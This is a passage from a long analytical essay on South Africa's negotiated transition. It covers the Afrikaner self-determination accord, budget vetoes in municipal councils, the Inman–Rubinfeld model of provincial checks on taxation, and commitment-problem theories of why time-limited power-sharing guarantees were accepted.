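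The Council considered the Pretoria region the most feasible, but the ANC would not negotiate over it and rejected separate Afrikaner councils as a form of double representation. In 1998 Valli Moosa, the minister for constitutional development, had told Parliament that developing the north-west as a home for Afrikaner culture was a legitimate aim within the constitution. But the government never responded to the final proposals, and in 2001 Parliament repealed the provisions on the Council with an ordinary Act.

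Section 235 of the final constitution retained the idea. It states that the self-determination of the South African people as a whole does not preclude "recognition of the notion" of self-determination for a community with a common culture and language. The section leaves the form to national legislation, but Parliament has never passed any.

Supporters of a *volkstaat* had objected to this wording before the Constitutional Court in 1996, arguing that the accord had created an expectation and that section 235 gave them nothing concrete. The judges replied that Principle XXXIV permitted self-determination but did not require it, whatever the parties had hoped. No territory existed, so there was nothing to entrench. The judges also doubted that such a territory could be exempt from the bill of rights, which ruled out any *volkstaat* that denied its black residents equal rights.

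In March 2026 the uMkhonto weSizwe Party announced that it would seek to repeal section 235. The party holds 58 seats and would need 267 votes.

### What a promise to negotiate achieved

Without giving up land or power, the ANC got Viljoen, the most capable military leader on the white right, to take part in the election and accept the result. He sat in Parliament until 2001. Bombings continued up to the election, but the general uprising that the ANC feared did not happen. A group called the Boeremag tried to start one in 2002, setting off several bombs and killing a woman in Soweto. It attracted few followers, and the courts later convicted its members of treason.

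It is difficult to say how much of this the accord caused. Viljoen had entered the election six weeks before he signed the accord, and the disaster in Bophuthatswana had already discredited armed resistance. The promises of early March probably mattered more, since they let him register a party without admitting defeat. The accord then made it harder for his rivals to claim that he had entered the election for nothing.

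Both sides could sign because they expected different things from the talks. Viljoen hoped that votes would prove his case for self-determination, while the ANC could expect that no proposed borders would satisfy both his supporters and the people already living within them. Delay helped the ANC because the Freedom Front became less able to threaten the state once its leaders were in Parliament and the officers who might have joined a revolt had made their careers in the new army.

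Afrikaners who had trusted the accord could fairly complain that the government let the negotiations lapse, but they had no remedy, because no court could order the ANC to agree to a *volkstaat*. School governing bodies had more protection, since they could go to court under section 247 if the government changed their powers without negotiating. The accord had also made votes the measure of support for self-determination, and the Freedom Front fell from nine seats to three in June 1999, two months after the Council reported.

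## Municipal councils and provinces

In the first democratic town councils, a fairly small minority could block the budget. This was the strongest veto in the settlement and one of the shortest-lived. White South Africans got no veto in the cabinet and no territory of their own, but the provinces offered longer protection than the council veto, because a party that lost nationally could still govern one of them. The American economists Robert Inman and Daniel Rubinfeld argue that this kept the new majority from taxing the old elite as heavily as it could have. The history of the Western Cape is hard to reconcile with their argument.

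### Half the wards for each side

Under apartheid, a typical white town had its own municipality, with shops and factories to tax, while the African township beside it had a separate, much poorer authority. The new councils joined the two. Under section 245(3) of the interim constitution (amended text on LegalB), voters chose 40% of a council's members by proportional representation and 60% in wards. Where a council covered both an established municipality and other areas, neither part could have less than half the wards, so each got exactly half, however many people lived there.

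The rule did not mention race, but it separated African areas from the rest. The established part excluded any place with one of three kinds of local body listed in the Republic of South Africa's *Local Government Transition Act, 1993* (1994): those in the homelands, the township authorities created under a 1982 Act, and bodies set up under the Black Administration Act of 1927. Coloured and Indian suburbs generally stayed in the established part with white suburbs.

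Suppose a town had 60 wards, with 20,000 voters in the established part and 80,000 in the township. Each side would get 30 wards. An established ward would have about 667 voters and a township ward about 2,667, so a vote in the established part would count four times as much in the ward elections as one in the township.

The rule could also favour Africans, who were a minority in much of the Western Cape. A small township there that shared a council with a large coloured and white town still got half the wards.

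### Thirty-four votes

Section 176 required at least two-thirds of all the members of a council to approve its budget. In a council of 100, that meant 67 votes in favour, so 34 members could block a budget by voting against it or staying away.

| Seats | Total | Blocking group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards in the established area | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Wards in the township | 30 | 0 | 30 |
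| Proportional seats | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 66 |

The 30 members from the established wards needed only four of the 40 proportional seats, and a party could win four with about a tenth of the vote. Even if the ANC won every other seat, it would be one vote short.

The veto worked only if these members voted together, and white, coloured and Indian wards did not always elect the same party. The members could block a budget but not pass one. A town without a budget would soon have trouble paying its staff and repairing its roads, which would hurt the suburbs too, so the veto was most useful for bargaining. Township members had the same veto and could use it against a budget that neglected the townships.

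Other rules encouraged compromise. Under section 177, a council's executive committee was to reflect the parties' strength and seek consensus. If it could not agree, two-thirds of its members could decide a matter, or a simple majority could refer it to the full council. Town planning decisions, which affect property values, required a majority of all councillors, though a 1995 amendment let councils delegate them.

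Section 179 gave property owners a further advantage by letting people vote wherever they were liable for rates, the local property tax, as well as where they lived. Someone with a house in Johannesburg and another on the coast could vote in both places. But section 178 required each municipality to have a uniform structure of rates, so a suburb could not keep its old, lower rates after joining a township.

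### From the first elections to December 2000

The Transition Act began with councils appointed by local negotiators. Negotiating forums had 90 days to agree on a structure, though the province could extend the deadline. Outside the big cities, forums could temporarily keep the existing councils under a joint committee responsible for essential services. The committee's budget had to include at least 10% of the councils' combined property rates for 1993/94, to improve and restore services. A white town could therefore delay a full merger, but it had to start sharing some money.

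The half-and-half rule applied separately within each municipality, so the boundaries mattered a great deal. In Cape Town, the NP-led province and the national government disagreed over which suburbs should share a municipality with the large African townships. The provincial minister, Peter Marais, needed the support of four of the six members of a committee for his plan. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Executive Council of the Western Cape Legislature and Others v President* (1995), he dismissed one member in May 1995, filled that seat and another vacant one, and then got the four votes he needed.

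Parliament had given President Mandela the power to amend the Transition Act by proclamation, and he used it in June to cancel both the appointments and the boundary decision. The province sued. On 22 September the Constitutional Court ruled that Parliament could not give the president its power to amend Acts. Mandela accepted the ruling, and Parliament met in emergency session on 12 October to repair the law, according to South African History Online's *12 October 1995*. The NP had won a case against the president, but its coalition partner controlled Parliament and could pass a new law within weeks.

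KwaZulu-Natal's government challenged that year's amendments to the interim constitution, including those to section 245, but the Constitutional Court of South Africa dismissed its case.

Most of the country voted on 1 November 1995. Boundary disputes delayed the vote in Cape Town until May 1996 and in KwaZulu-Natal until June. The political scientist Tom Lodge told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that he expected the ANC to win almost everywhere except in parts of Pretoria, one of the few metropolitan areas with a clear white majority. The ANC won most councils but often needed other parties' votes to pass a budget.

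The veto did not protect Johannesburg's richest suburbs from higher taxes. In 1996 the city's municipalities adopted a common property rate, which meant steep increases in Sandton, a wealthy business and residential district. Many owners refused to pay the increase, and some sued. The Constitutional Court dismissed their appeal in 1998. The boycott and lawsuit suggest that the owners' councillors could not, or would not, block the budget.

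In Pretoria, residents of the old white municipality paid for metered water and electricity, while residents of two townships paid a flat rate, often less than the cost of what they used. A white resident objected. In 1998 the Constitutional Court accepted the different tariffs as a temporary measure but found that the council had discriminated unfairly by suing only residents of the white areas for unpaid bills. This protection came from the equality clause rather than the special rules for councils, and it did not depend on how many seats anyone held.

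The ward rule applied only to the first elections, but the members elected under it served for about five years. A March 1996 amendment also protected the new councils from abolition or redrawing for three years, unless Parliament passed an Act or the provincial premier and the national minister agreed on a change.

Section 176 lapsed with the interim constitution in February 1997. Under section 160 of the final constitution, a municipal budget needs only a majority of all members, or 51 in a council of 100. The Transition Act continued to govern the old councils until voters replaced them. In a dispute over the law on the new municipalities, the Constitutional Court noted that fresh elections were due by 1 November 2000. They took place on 5 December. By then the special position of the established areas had ended completely.

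### Provinces that spend but hardly tax

On 27 April 1994, nine provinces replaced the four old ones and the ten homelands. The new provinces became responsible for schools, health care, housing and welfare, though Parliament could also legislate on these subjects. The NP and the IFP had wanted the provinces to have substantial taxing powers. The ANC refused, so most of a province's money comes from the national government.

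Inman and Rubinfeld write that the negotiators drew the provincial boundaries so that the IFP could win KwaZulu-Natal and the NP could win the Western Cape and the rural Northern Cape. The IFP won KwaZulu-Natal, and the NP won the Western Cape, where Hernus Kriel, one of the cabinet conservatives who had opposed a deal with the ANC, became premier. But the ANC took 15 of the 30 seats in the Northern Cape and formed the government there.

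Separate national and provincial ballots also helped parties with a strong regional following. According to the ACE Project, which publishes material on elections, the ANC had insisted on a single ballot for both the National Assembly and the provincial legislature until a few months before the vote, when it agreed to two. This let voters support one party for national government and another for the province.

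The provinces had their own version of the cabinet guarantee. Until 30 April 1999, any party with at least 10% of the seats in a provincial legislature could claim posts in the provincial executive. The ANC therefore had ministers in Kriel's government, just as the NP did in Mandela's.

### A province and a government that can hurt each other

In *Federal Institutions and the Democratic Transition*, Inman and Rubinfeld (2008) use this division of powers to explain how a poor majority could credibly promise not to tax the rich to the limit. Both had advised the commission that recommended how to share national revenue, and then several government departments.

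In their model, the poor majority controls the national government, which sets the tax on the elite and gives the proceeds to the provinces. The elite controls one province, which provides schooling, health care and other services to many of the poor. The national government can hurt the elite by raising the tax, and the elite can hurt the poor by diverting money meant for the province's poor residents.

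The national government can check whether a province has hired enough teachers and nurses, but it cannot easily trace the rest of the grant. By Inman and Rubinfeld's figures, the Western Cape received 2,710 rand per person in 2009/10 and needed 2,168 rand for the required services. It could quietly spend some of the remaining 542 rand on facilities for the better-off, a diversion they call "capture". The province always captures a little, and threatens to capture much more if the national government imposes the maximum tax. In a summary for general readers, they compare the threat to a work slowdown in one part of the country.

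In the model, the national government would spend more if it responded by bypassing the province and running the services itself. The elite province has better-trained staff on the same civil service wages, and they would leave or do less work under central control.

The threat is credible only under two conditions:

- **The border constraint.** Enough poor people must live in the elite's province for heavy capture to hurt the majority and to bring the elite more than the resulting protests cost it. But there cannot be so many that they outvote the elite.
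- **The assignment constraint.** The province's services must matter enough, and it must provide them cheaply enough, that the national government would rather tolerate some capture than take over. But the required services must not use up the whole grant, or there would be nothing left to capture.

### Why patience matters

If the two sides dealt with each other only once, the national government would impose the maximum tax, since it would never face the consequences. In the model, they therefore play the same game every year without a fixed end. Each follows a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other side breaks the bargain and then punishing it forever.

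Suppose that breaking the bargain would gain the majority an amount G this year and cost it L in every later year. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one rand received next year. The majority keeps the bargain if

G < L × δ / (1 − δ).

Inman and Rubinfeld try two values for the majority's discount factor, the weight it gives a loss next year relative to the same loss this year. The first, 0.93, matches a real interest rate of 8% and makes all future losses together worth about 13 times one year's loss. The second, 0.33, comes from research on poor South African borrowers who faced very high interest rates, and makes future losses worth only about half of one year's loss. A majority this impatient would break the bargain for a much smaller gain, so it needs higher spending each year to stay in it.

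### What the calibration found

In *Understanding the Democratic Transition in South Africa*, Inman and Rubinfeld (2012) use a model with numbers chosen to match the real economy. They estimate that the government would raise the most money with a redistributive tax averaging 32,000 rand per elite adult, about 37% of the elite's average income. A higher tax would raise less because of tax avoidance. With the province as a check, the elite would pay an average of 29,600 rand per adult, 7.5% less.

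They measure services by the number of public employees per poor adult, multiplied by the employees' years of training.

| Condition | Permitted range | Their estimate for South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Border: share of the country's poor adults living in the Western Cape | Up to 19.2%; the minimum rises with the level of services | 18.4% |
| Assignment: level of required services | Above 0.58 and up to 0.86 | 0.54 in 1999/2000; 0.85 in 2009/10 |

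State spending on poorer people rose after apartheid. In constant 2000 rand, the state spent about 525 rand per head annually on education, health care and income support for them between 1977 and 1993. Spending on these services and housing was 2,189 rand per head in 1995/96 and 3,213 rand in 2009/10. The first figure excludes payments to homeland leaders, which the economists put at about 1,500 rand per head. Much of that money may never have reached the poor, but including it would make the increase much smaller.

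Inman and Rubinfeld also find that both groups gained from democracy. They assume that incomes would have shrunk by 0.8% a year under continued apartheid and project growth of 2.65% a year under democracy, over 70 years. The average elite adult then gains about 413,000 rand in present value with provinces and 396,000 rand without them. By these estimates, the elite should have accepted democracy even without a province to protect it. South Africa's weak growth since 2015 makes the size of these gains doubtful too.

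### Problems with the numbers

The border estimate cannot be right. To reach 18.4%, the calibration places 4.8 million elite adults and 4.6 million poor adults in the Western Cape, but the 1996 census counted fewer than 4 million people there, including children. If the elite outnumbered the poor, the province had at most 2 million poor adults, or 8% of the 25 million in the country. The province could therefore do less than half as much harm to the average poor South African as the model assumes.

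The model's "elite" is also much larger than the white population. The model starts with 9.6 million elite adults, while the census counted 4.4 million white people of all ages. At best, then, the model explains how better-off taxpayers of every race protected themselves.

Some of the other inputs come from studies of other countries. The estimate of how much a province could capture relies on a study of school funding in Uganda, and the estimate of the cost of protests relies on research into American city riots of the 1960s. These may be the best figures available, but they cannot support precise predictions. In the 2008 paper, as revised in 2011, the range of spending acceptable to both sides is only 3,187 to 3,304 rand per person for a patient majority, and 3,261 to 3,304 rand for an impatient one.

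The model also poorly fits the first years of democracy, when the elite had most reason to worry. In the 2012 version, services under Mandela were below the minimum at which the province's threat would work. Spending under Mandela and in Thabo Mbeki's early budgets was about three-quarters of what the majority would have demanded according to the model. Inman and Rubinfeld attribute the difference to the ANC leaders' own decision to hold back, perhaps to reassure the elite. That is plausible, but it means that much of the restraint the model attributes to the province came from the leaders' own choices.

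### Who governed the Western Cape

The argument depends on the elite controlling the Western Cape. Inman and Rubinfeld state that the NP, the DA and their allies had held the province since the first elections. The ANC never won more than 45% of the vote there, as they point out, but it still came to power through a coalition.

| Period | Government of the Western Cape |
|---|---|
| 1994–1999 | NP premiers; the ANC had a right to posts in the executive |
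| 1999–2001 | New National Party and Democratic Party, which joined to form the DA in 2000 |
| December 2001–April 2004 | New National Party premiers, in coalition with the ANC |
| April 2004–May 2009 | ANC premiers |
| Since May 2009 | DA premiers |

When the New National Party left the DA in 2001, it brought the ANC into the provincial government. In 2004 the ANC won 19 of the 42 seats, and its member Ebrahim Rasool became premier. Defections from the New National Party the next year gave the ANC a majority.

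In 2006, the DA led the coalition governing the city of Cape Town, while the ANC ran the province. The provincial minister for local government, Richard Dyantyi, proposed replacing the city's executive mayor with a committee system, which would have given the ANC more representation, according to Wanted in Africa's *Democratic Alliance stands firm in Cape Town*. The ANC, now a minority in the city, was asking for the kind of shared executive that section 177 had once offered white councillors. Dyantyi dropped the plan after the city agreed to let the ANC chair seven sub-councils instead of five, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Zille, Dyantyi strike deal on Cape Town* (2006).

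The ANC therefore shared or held power for more than seven years in the province that was supposed to keep it in check. The national government's first budget after the ANC joined the provincial government cut the top rate of income tax from 42% to 40%. The company tax rate fell from 30% to 28% between 2005 and 2008, and the Treasury ran small surpluses in 2006/07 and 2007/08. If the threat of capture had been holding taxes down, the national government should have raised them sharply. A government determined to redistribute as much as it could would not have cut taxes or run surpluses.

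The evidence on spending is less clear. In Inman and Rubinfeld's figures, redistributive spending was 2,302 rand per head in 2001/02, stayed below that level for the next three years, and then rose to 3,005 rand by 2008/09. Removing the check could explain this rise, which would support the model, but the economy was also growing quickly, so the government could spend more while cutting tax rates. Spending also rose again in 2009/10, after the DA had won the province.

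A better defence is that the ANC expected to lose the Western Cape again, as it did in 2009, and did not want to provoke a future DA government. The New National Party also held the premiership until 2004, but its premiers needed the ANC's votes to stay in office, so they could hardly have diverted money from ANC supporters as a punishment. Between 2004 and 2009 there was no elite government to carry out the threat.

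From 2006 a new national agency also took over the payment of pensions, child grants and disability grants, a service that the model leaves with the provinces. This reduced what an elite province could threaten, but the national government did not raise taxes to the maximum. Control of the Western Cape therefore does not explain why national taxes stayed moderate, though it may have mattered a great deal to voters there.

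### The warning about an impatient majority

In 2012 Inman and Rubinfeld thought the bargain was close to breaking down. Mbeki had lost the ANC leadership to Jacob Zuma in 2007, and the party's left wing wanted much more spending. Required services had reached 0.85, just below the limit of 0.86. The province could no longer make a credible threat above that limit, and they warned that maximum taxation and central control might follow. They also mentioned the possible nationalisation of mines and expropriation of white-owned land.

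Pressure for more spending continued. In December 2017 Zuma announced free university education for students from poor and working-class families. Inman and Rubinfeld had quoted a senior ANC figure who asked how the country could pay for free education without nationalising the mines. The government left the mines in private hands and raised value-added tax, which everyone pays, from 14% to 15% in 2018.

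Richer taxpayers did pay more after the top rate of income tax rose to 41% in 2015 and 45% in 2017, when the DA governed the Western Cape with its own majority. The rate had fallen while the ANC was in the provincial government and rose when it was not, the opposite of what we would expect from the model. Company tax fell again, to 27%. The provinces still run most schools and public hospitals.

Zuma kept the ANC's radicals from taking over the party. In 2012 the ANC expelled Julius Malema, the youth leader who had demanded nationalisation and expropriation. He then founded the Economic Freedom Fighters, which has never won more than about 11% of the national vote.

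The ANC's voters did lose patience, but many stayed at home or voted for other parties instead of pushing the ANC to raise taxes. In the 2016 municipal elections, its share of the vote fell to about 53% and it lost control of several of the largest cities, according to Morning Star's *South Africa*. After the 2021 municipal elections, it needed the IFP's support to have any chance of governing Johannesburg, Ekurhuleni and eThekwini, the Mail & Guardian reported.

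Inman and Rubinfeld also considered whether a strong centrist party might keep redistribution within limits by breaking the ANC's hold on Parliament. In their 2008 paper, as later revised, they thought this unlikely in the near term. The ANC kept its national majority, and with it the power to raise taxes alone, until 2024.

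## Why temporary guarantees were enough

The ANC's restraint cannot have depended on a province that it helped to govern for seven years, or on the cabinet, where the NP could not block anything and would lose its right to seats on a known date. White leaders still gave up the army and the administration in 1994, and hardly anyone took up arms when the guarantee lapsed in 1999. According to a well-known theory of war, leaders in their position would hold on to power while they could.

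### Why not fight before the protection ends?

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer. They may still fight if one side is about to become stronger, because its rival cannot rely on its promises of moderation. The declining side then attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion or think the other side's leaders are dishonest.

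Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a general condition. Two sides fight when power shifts by more from one period to the next than peace would save them. He applies it to coups, civil wars and democratic transitions as well as to wars between states. For two very patient sides facing a single shift in power, the condition becomes

Δ × (1 − c) > c,

where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning a war, and c is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy.

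This example uses invented numbers. A minority and a majority divide a prize worth 1 a year. The minority has an even chance of winning a war today but only a one-in-ten chance after it gives up the army. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize.

1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year to the minority.
2. After the handover, the majority could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to take less. That leaves at most 0.28 for the minority.
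3. Even if the majority offered the whole prize in the first year, a patient minority would prefer 0.4 every year to 0.28 every year after that. It fights.

The formula gives the same answer, because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. Peace becomes possible only if a war would destroy more than about 29% of the prize.

A temporary guarantee does not obviously help. The NP could see in 1993 that its guarantee of cabinet seats would end in 1999, by which time the ANC would have commanded the army for five years. If white people would be defenceless then, the NP needed to refuse the deal before it handed over power.

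### The term and what comes after it

Whether the minority should refuse depends on what it expects after the guarantee ends. Suppose it gets x a year while the guarantee lasts, y a year afterwards, and W a year if it holds on to power instead. Let d be its discount factor. The minority accepts a guarantee of T years if

x(1 − d^T) + y × d^T ≥ W.

The left side is a weighted average of life during the guarantee and life after it. If d is 0.9, the first five years get 41% of the weight and all later years together get 59%.

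In the table, W is 0.4, as in the first illustration, and x is 0.5. These numbers are also invented. The last column assumes a 10% risk in each year from the second on that the majority ends the guarantee early and leaves the minority with y.

| Yearly payoff after expiry (y) | Shortest acceptable term, d = 0.9 | More patient minority, d = 0.95 | d = 0.9, with a 10% yearly risk of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
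| 0 | 16 years | 32 years | No term is long enough |
| 0.3 | 7 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 0.35 | 4 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| 0.4 | None needed | None needed | None needed |

The minority's yearly payoff after the guarantee expires, y, matters more than the length of the guarantee. The minority needs 16 years of protection if it expects to lose everything afterwards, but only four if it expects 0.35 a year. A five-year guarantee like South Africa's is enough only if y is at least 0.33. Once y reaches 0.4, the minority does as well under majority rule as by holding on to power, so it needs no guarantee.

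In Powell's setting, the majority could credibly promise to leave the minority no more than 0.28, because it could take the rest by force. A larger promise would be credible only if the majority had another reason for restraint, such as needing the minority's taxes and skills or being willing to obey a court that it could ignore.

### After the army changes hands

The formula for T assumes that the majority keeps its promise for the whole term. The minority cannot enforce that promise by threatening to fight, because W falls as soon as the army and the administration change hands. The minority's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in ten, so fighting is worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year.

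This helps to explain why white South Africans did not revolt in 1999. A minority that gets 0.3 a year after the guarantee lapses has no reason to start a war that would bring it 0.08. But the same fall in W makes the guarantee easy to break. In the second year, the majority could cut the minority's share from 0.5 to 0.1, and the minority would still do better by giving in than by fighting.

Doubt about the promise can therefore change the result a great deal. With y at 0.3, a 10% yearly risk of breach more than doubles the term the minority needs, and with a 20% risk no term would be long enough. With y at 0.35, the 10% risk adds only a year, because a minority that expects to do reasonably well without protection has less to lose if the protection ends early.

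As a partial remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising side limit its own new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting their rivals take compensating territory. The ANC did something similar when it accepted Constitutional Principles that it could not amend and a court that could reject its constitution. An ANC government could still have ignored both, but it would have had to do so openly.

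The speed of the transfer matters too. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two sides bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight if each concession changes the balance of force only slightly, but a sudden, fairly large change can lead to war. If war destroys a fixed share c of the prize, Powell calculates that the threshold is c/(1 − c), or 0.25 in the illustration.

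The ANC gained legal control of the army in a single day, when Mandela became commander-in-chief, but its practical control of the state grew over several years, as the model requires for peace. The last head of the old army led the new one until 1998, and white managers still held most of the middle ranks of the administration in late 1996. The ANC would therefore have found it hard to turn these institutions against white people in 1994.

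### The cost of holding on

So far the illustration has kept W constant until the handover. In reality, the NP's alternative was getting worse every year as the economy declined and the ANC showed it could call most workers out on strike.

If the 0.4 that the minority gets from holding on shrinks by 5% a year, it is worth no more than a steady 0.28. A minority that expected 0.3 under majority rule would then accept majority rule without any guarantee. The NP retreated from its demand for a permanent veto as its position weakened, which fits this explanation.

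A 2008 paper by the economists Inman and Rubinfeld, who also modelled the provinces' role, treats the decision similarly. In their model, democracy brings the elite higher taxes but faster growth, and the elite prefers it to apartheid if it discounts future income at a lower rate than the return on the transition. A patient elite is therefore easier to persuade, whereas a patient minority in the table above is harder to persuade because its position gets worse when the guarantee ends. Patience makes people easier to persuade only if they expect to be better off in the long run under majority rule than by holding on to power.

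The ANC made concessions even though the NP was weak because delay was hurting the ANC too, as Joe Slovo had argued in 1992. If delay had hurt only the NP, the ANC could have waited for better terms. Since both sides were losing from it, a deal that neither liked could still be better than continuing without one.

### Wealth that did not depend on a cabinet seat

White South Africans still had their degrees, savings and houses after the power-sharing guarantee expired on 30 April 1999. The property clause had no expiry date, and white people still owned most privately held farmland nearly two decades later. They had lost control of the government, but most of their advantages over other South Africans were outside government.

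White South Africans could also leave, and several hundred thousand have emigrated since 1994, many with skills that other countries wanted. Moving money was harder because of exchange controls, but the government relaxed these as the cabinet guarantee ran out. From July 1997 individuals could invest up to R200,000 abroad. In 1999 the government allowed Anglo American, South African Breweries and Old Mutual, three of the country's largest companies, to move their main stock-market listings to London. A government that taxes mobile people and companies too heavily may lose them, which gives it a reason for restraint that does not depend on any promise. Farmers had much less of this protection because they could not move their land.

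Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, argue that outgoing elites use constitutions designed under a dictatorship to protect themselves, and that democracy then changes much less than its supporters hoped. They calculate that 66% of new democracies between 1800 and 2006 inherited such a constitution. They see South Africa as an example, and point out that black South Africans earn on average a sixth of what white South Africans earn and that inequality rose after apartheid ended.

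They overstate all three legal guarantees when they write that the cabinet was to decide by consensus, that a sunset clause protected officials from replacement, and that the NP effectively had a veto over the country's institutional design. An elected assembly wrote the final constitution.

The distinction between the two constitutions matters for Albertus and Menaldo's theory. In an earlier article, *Gaming Democracy* (2013), they argue that elites may prefer democracy to dictatorship if they can first put obstacles to redistribution in place, because dictators sometimes seize rich people's property too. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, they add that redistribution is greater where a democracy replaces the old elite's constitution with its own.

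South Africa replaced its constitution in 1996, though within principles that the old government had helped to negotiate. State spending on poorer people rose a great deal, but land changed hands slowly, even though the new constitution gave the government more power to redistribute it than the interim one had. This suggests that white wealth survived more because ANC governments chose not to target it than because of obstacles the NP had written into law.

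### What the ANC needed

The ANC made that choice partly because it needed investment and tax revenue to pay for what it had promised. On 14 June 1996, after a sharp fall in the rand, the government announced an economic programme called Growth, Employment and Redistribution. It promised to reduce budget deficits, privatise some state assets and loosen exchange controls. The ANC's trade-union allies opposed the programme.

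The NP's ministers left the cabinet two weeks later, so they could not have enforced this programme. The ANC did not abandon it after they left. The government kept deficits low for years and cut the top rate of income tax in the early 2000s. If the ANC had been cautious only because the NP was in the cabinet, it would have changed course in July 1996.

The ANC also needed the old state's administrators, but that need explains less of what happened later. Black managers became the majority in the public service by the early 2000s. If dependence on white officials had been the main restraint, we would expect the government to have treated white people more harshly as that dependence declined. Instead, it cut taxes on high incomes in the same years, when it still needed taxpayers and investors.

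### The dangerous years came first

A short guarantee also makes sense if most of the danger comes at the beginning. Political violence killed roughly 14,000 people between mid-1990 and the election of April 1994. Most of the dead were black, and much of the fighting was between supporters of the ANC and the IFP. By the late 1990s it was killing a few hundred people a year.

White people faced a different set of risks, including a military revolt and reprisals by a government with no record in office. These risks also shrank as the white right entered Parliament and the army settled under its new government. By 1998 white people had four years of evidence about how an ANC government would behave, so they could estimate y in the formula more reliably than in 1993.

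The NP's early exit from the cabinet supports this explanation. The party gave up almost three years of guaranteed seats, and no serious unrest followed. The danger lasted longer with the IFP, which had armed supporters in KwaZulu-Natal, and the ANC under Thabo Mbeki chose to keep IFP ministers in the cabinet for five years after the requirement ended.

The negotiators arrived at the five-year term by bargaining, and nobody in 1993 could have known that it would be long enough. If there had been a mutiny in 2000, the same term would have looked reckless.

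### Rules that outlasted the cabinet seats

Cross-country research gives some support to the idea that lasting institutions did more than the temporary ones. Johnson's *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* examines 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. A group that expects to lose the coming election, and will have disarmed by then, does best to break the deal while it can still fight, which Johnson calls pre-emptive defection. Permanent rules that keep losers in politics can remove this temptation, but a coalition that ends with the transition does not.

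For an average conflict, Johnson's model predicts the following chances that fighting between the two sides will stop within six months and stay stopped for at least five years:

| Political power-sharing in the settlement | Predicted chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| None of any kind | 58% |
| Temporary coalition | 22% |
| Lasting constitutional rules | 94% |

These figures look bad for sunset clauses, but South Africa does not fit neatly into one category. Johnson classes it as a case of lasting rules because of the National Peace Accord of September 1991, which dealt with policing, the conduct of political parties and local peace committees. The parties signed that accord more than two years before they agreed on the interim constitution. The 1993 settlement combined a temporary coalition with proportional representation and elected provinces. In Johnson's regression, lasting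 rules raise the odds of peace slightly more than a temporary coalition lowers them, so a settlement with both should do a little better than one with neither.

The theory also has to be reversed to fit South Africa. It describes rebels who must disarm and then face a governing party that is likely to win, whereas South Africa's governing party, the NP, had the stronger army and expected to lose. The NP had a similar incentive to defect, but Johnson's percentages come from settlements with rebel groups, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds for an outgoing government.

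*Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* reports strong evidence that governments decide strategically whether to share power, partly according to how threatening a group is. Settlements with lasting guarantees may therefore have had better prospects from the start. Johnson looked for earlier conditions that would predict power-sharing and found no clear pattern, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

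*Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016) uses data on 19 institutions in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010 to examine which ones help democracies last. Guaranteed places for particular groups help only in countries that have recently had a civil conflict. Institutions that limit whoever is in power, such as independent courts and protection for religious freedom, help with or without a recent conflict.

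South Africa followed this order, guaranteeing parties a place in government for the first five years and relying on courts and rights after that. The study also finds that giving power to regional governments tends to destabilise democracies after a conflict, though this did not happen in South Africa. Whether a democracy survives is a different question from whether a minority feels safe enough to give up power, but a minority that relies on courts and elections has a strong interest in preserving both.

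These institutions mattered more once the NP had collapsed. Handley, Murray and Simeon, in *Learning to Lose*, note that the parliamentary opposition was weak and look for other checks on the ANC, including the courts, independent agencies, provinces, the media and the ANC's own internal divisions. They cite December 2007, when ANC members removed Mbeki as party leader. White voters had no special role in most of these checks, but they still benefited because others could restrain the government.

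The weakness in this explanation is that the NP could not be sure in 1993 what the lasting institutions would be. Owners, for example, had to trust that the elected assembly would write an acceptable property clause, though they had good economic reasons to think it would.

### Politicians who expected more votes

NP leaders may also have overestimated their party's prospects. De Klerk hoped first to extend the coalition beyond 1999 and then to make the NP the alternative government, but the party won only seven seats in the 2004 election.

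For the party itself, y turned out to be close to zero. In the illustration, a group with that prospect needs 16 years of protection, so five would be far too few. But if NP leaders expected to remain a large party that the ANC would want as a partner, they might have put y at 0.35, which makes four years enough. That mistake could explain why they accepted a term that was too short for them.

It explains much less about their voters. A white voter who lost faith in the NP could support the Democratic Party at the next election and keep the same house, job and legal rights. If white people's security had depended on the NP, its collapse should have set off a crisis, but most white voters changed parties instead.

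### A veto that nobody can end

The ANC had its own reason to insist on an end date. In *Ethnic Power Sharing*, Horowitz (2014) counts 78 countries with at least one serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 adopted some form of ethnic power-sharing in central government, and only nine of those arrangements lasted more than five years.

Horowitz explains that majorities usually accept strong guarantees for minorities only when the majorities are temporarily weak. They come to resent the arrangement as they recover, but by then the minority can often use its veto to block attempts to remove that veto. Foreign governments that helped negotiate the deal may also defend it. Bosnia and Belgium have had long periods of stalemate under such rules. In Cyprus, the Greek majority abandoned power-sharing in 1963, within three years of its start, with disastrous results.

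The NP's 1991 proposals could have led South Africa into the same position. A white minority with a permanent say in every cabinet decision would have had little reason to give it up, and the ANC could have changed the system only by breaking the constitution. The sunset clause avoided this problem because the parties agreed, before anyone took office, how the guarantees would end.

In a footnote, Horowitz calls the South African conditions "quite idiosyncratic" and argues that minorities strong enough to demand such guarantees will not normally accept an end date. The NP fits that rule until 1992, since it held out for permanent power-sharing as long as it thought it might succeed. By 1993 it could no longer expect to stop majority rule but could still make the transition very difficult for the ANC, so a time-limited guarantee suited it. Horowitz's count leaves out agreements that were meant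 to be temporary, so it cannot be used to judge how often such bargains work elsewhere.

### Zimbabwe's expired guarantees

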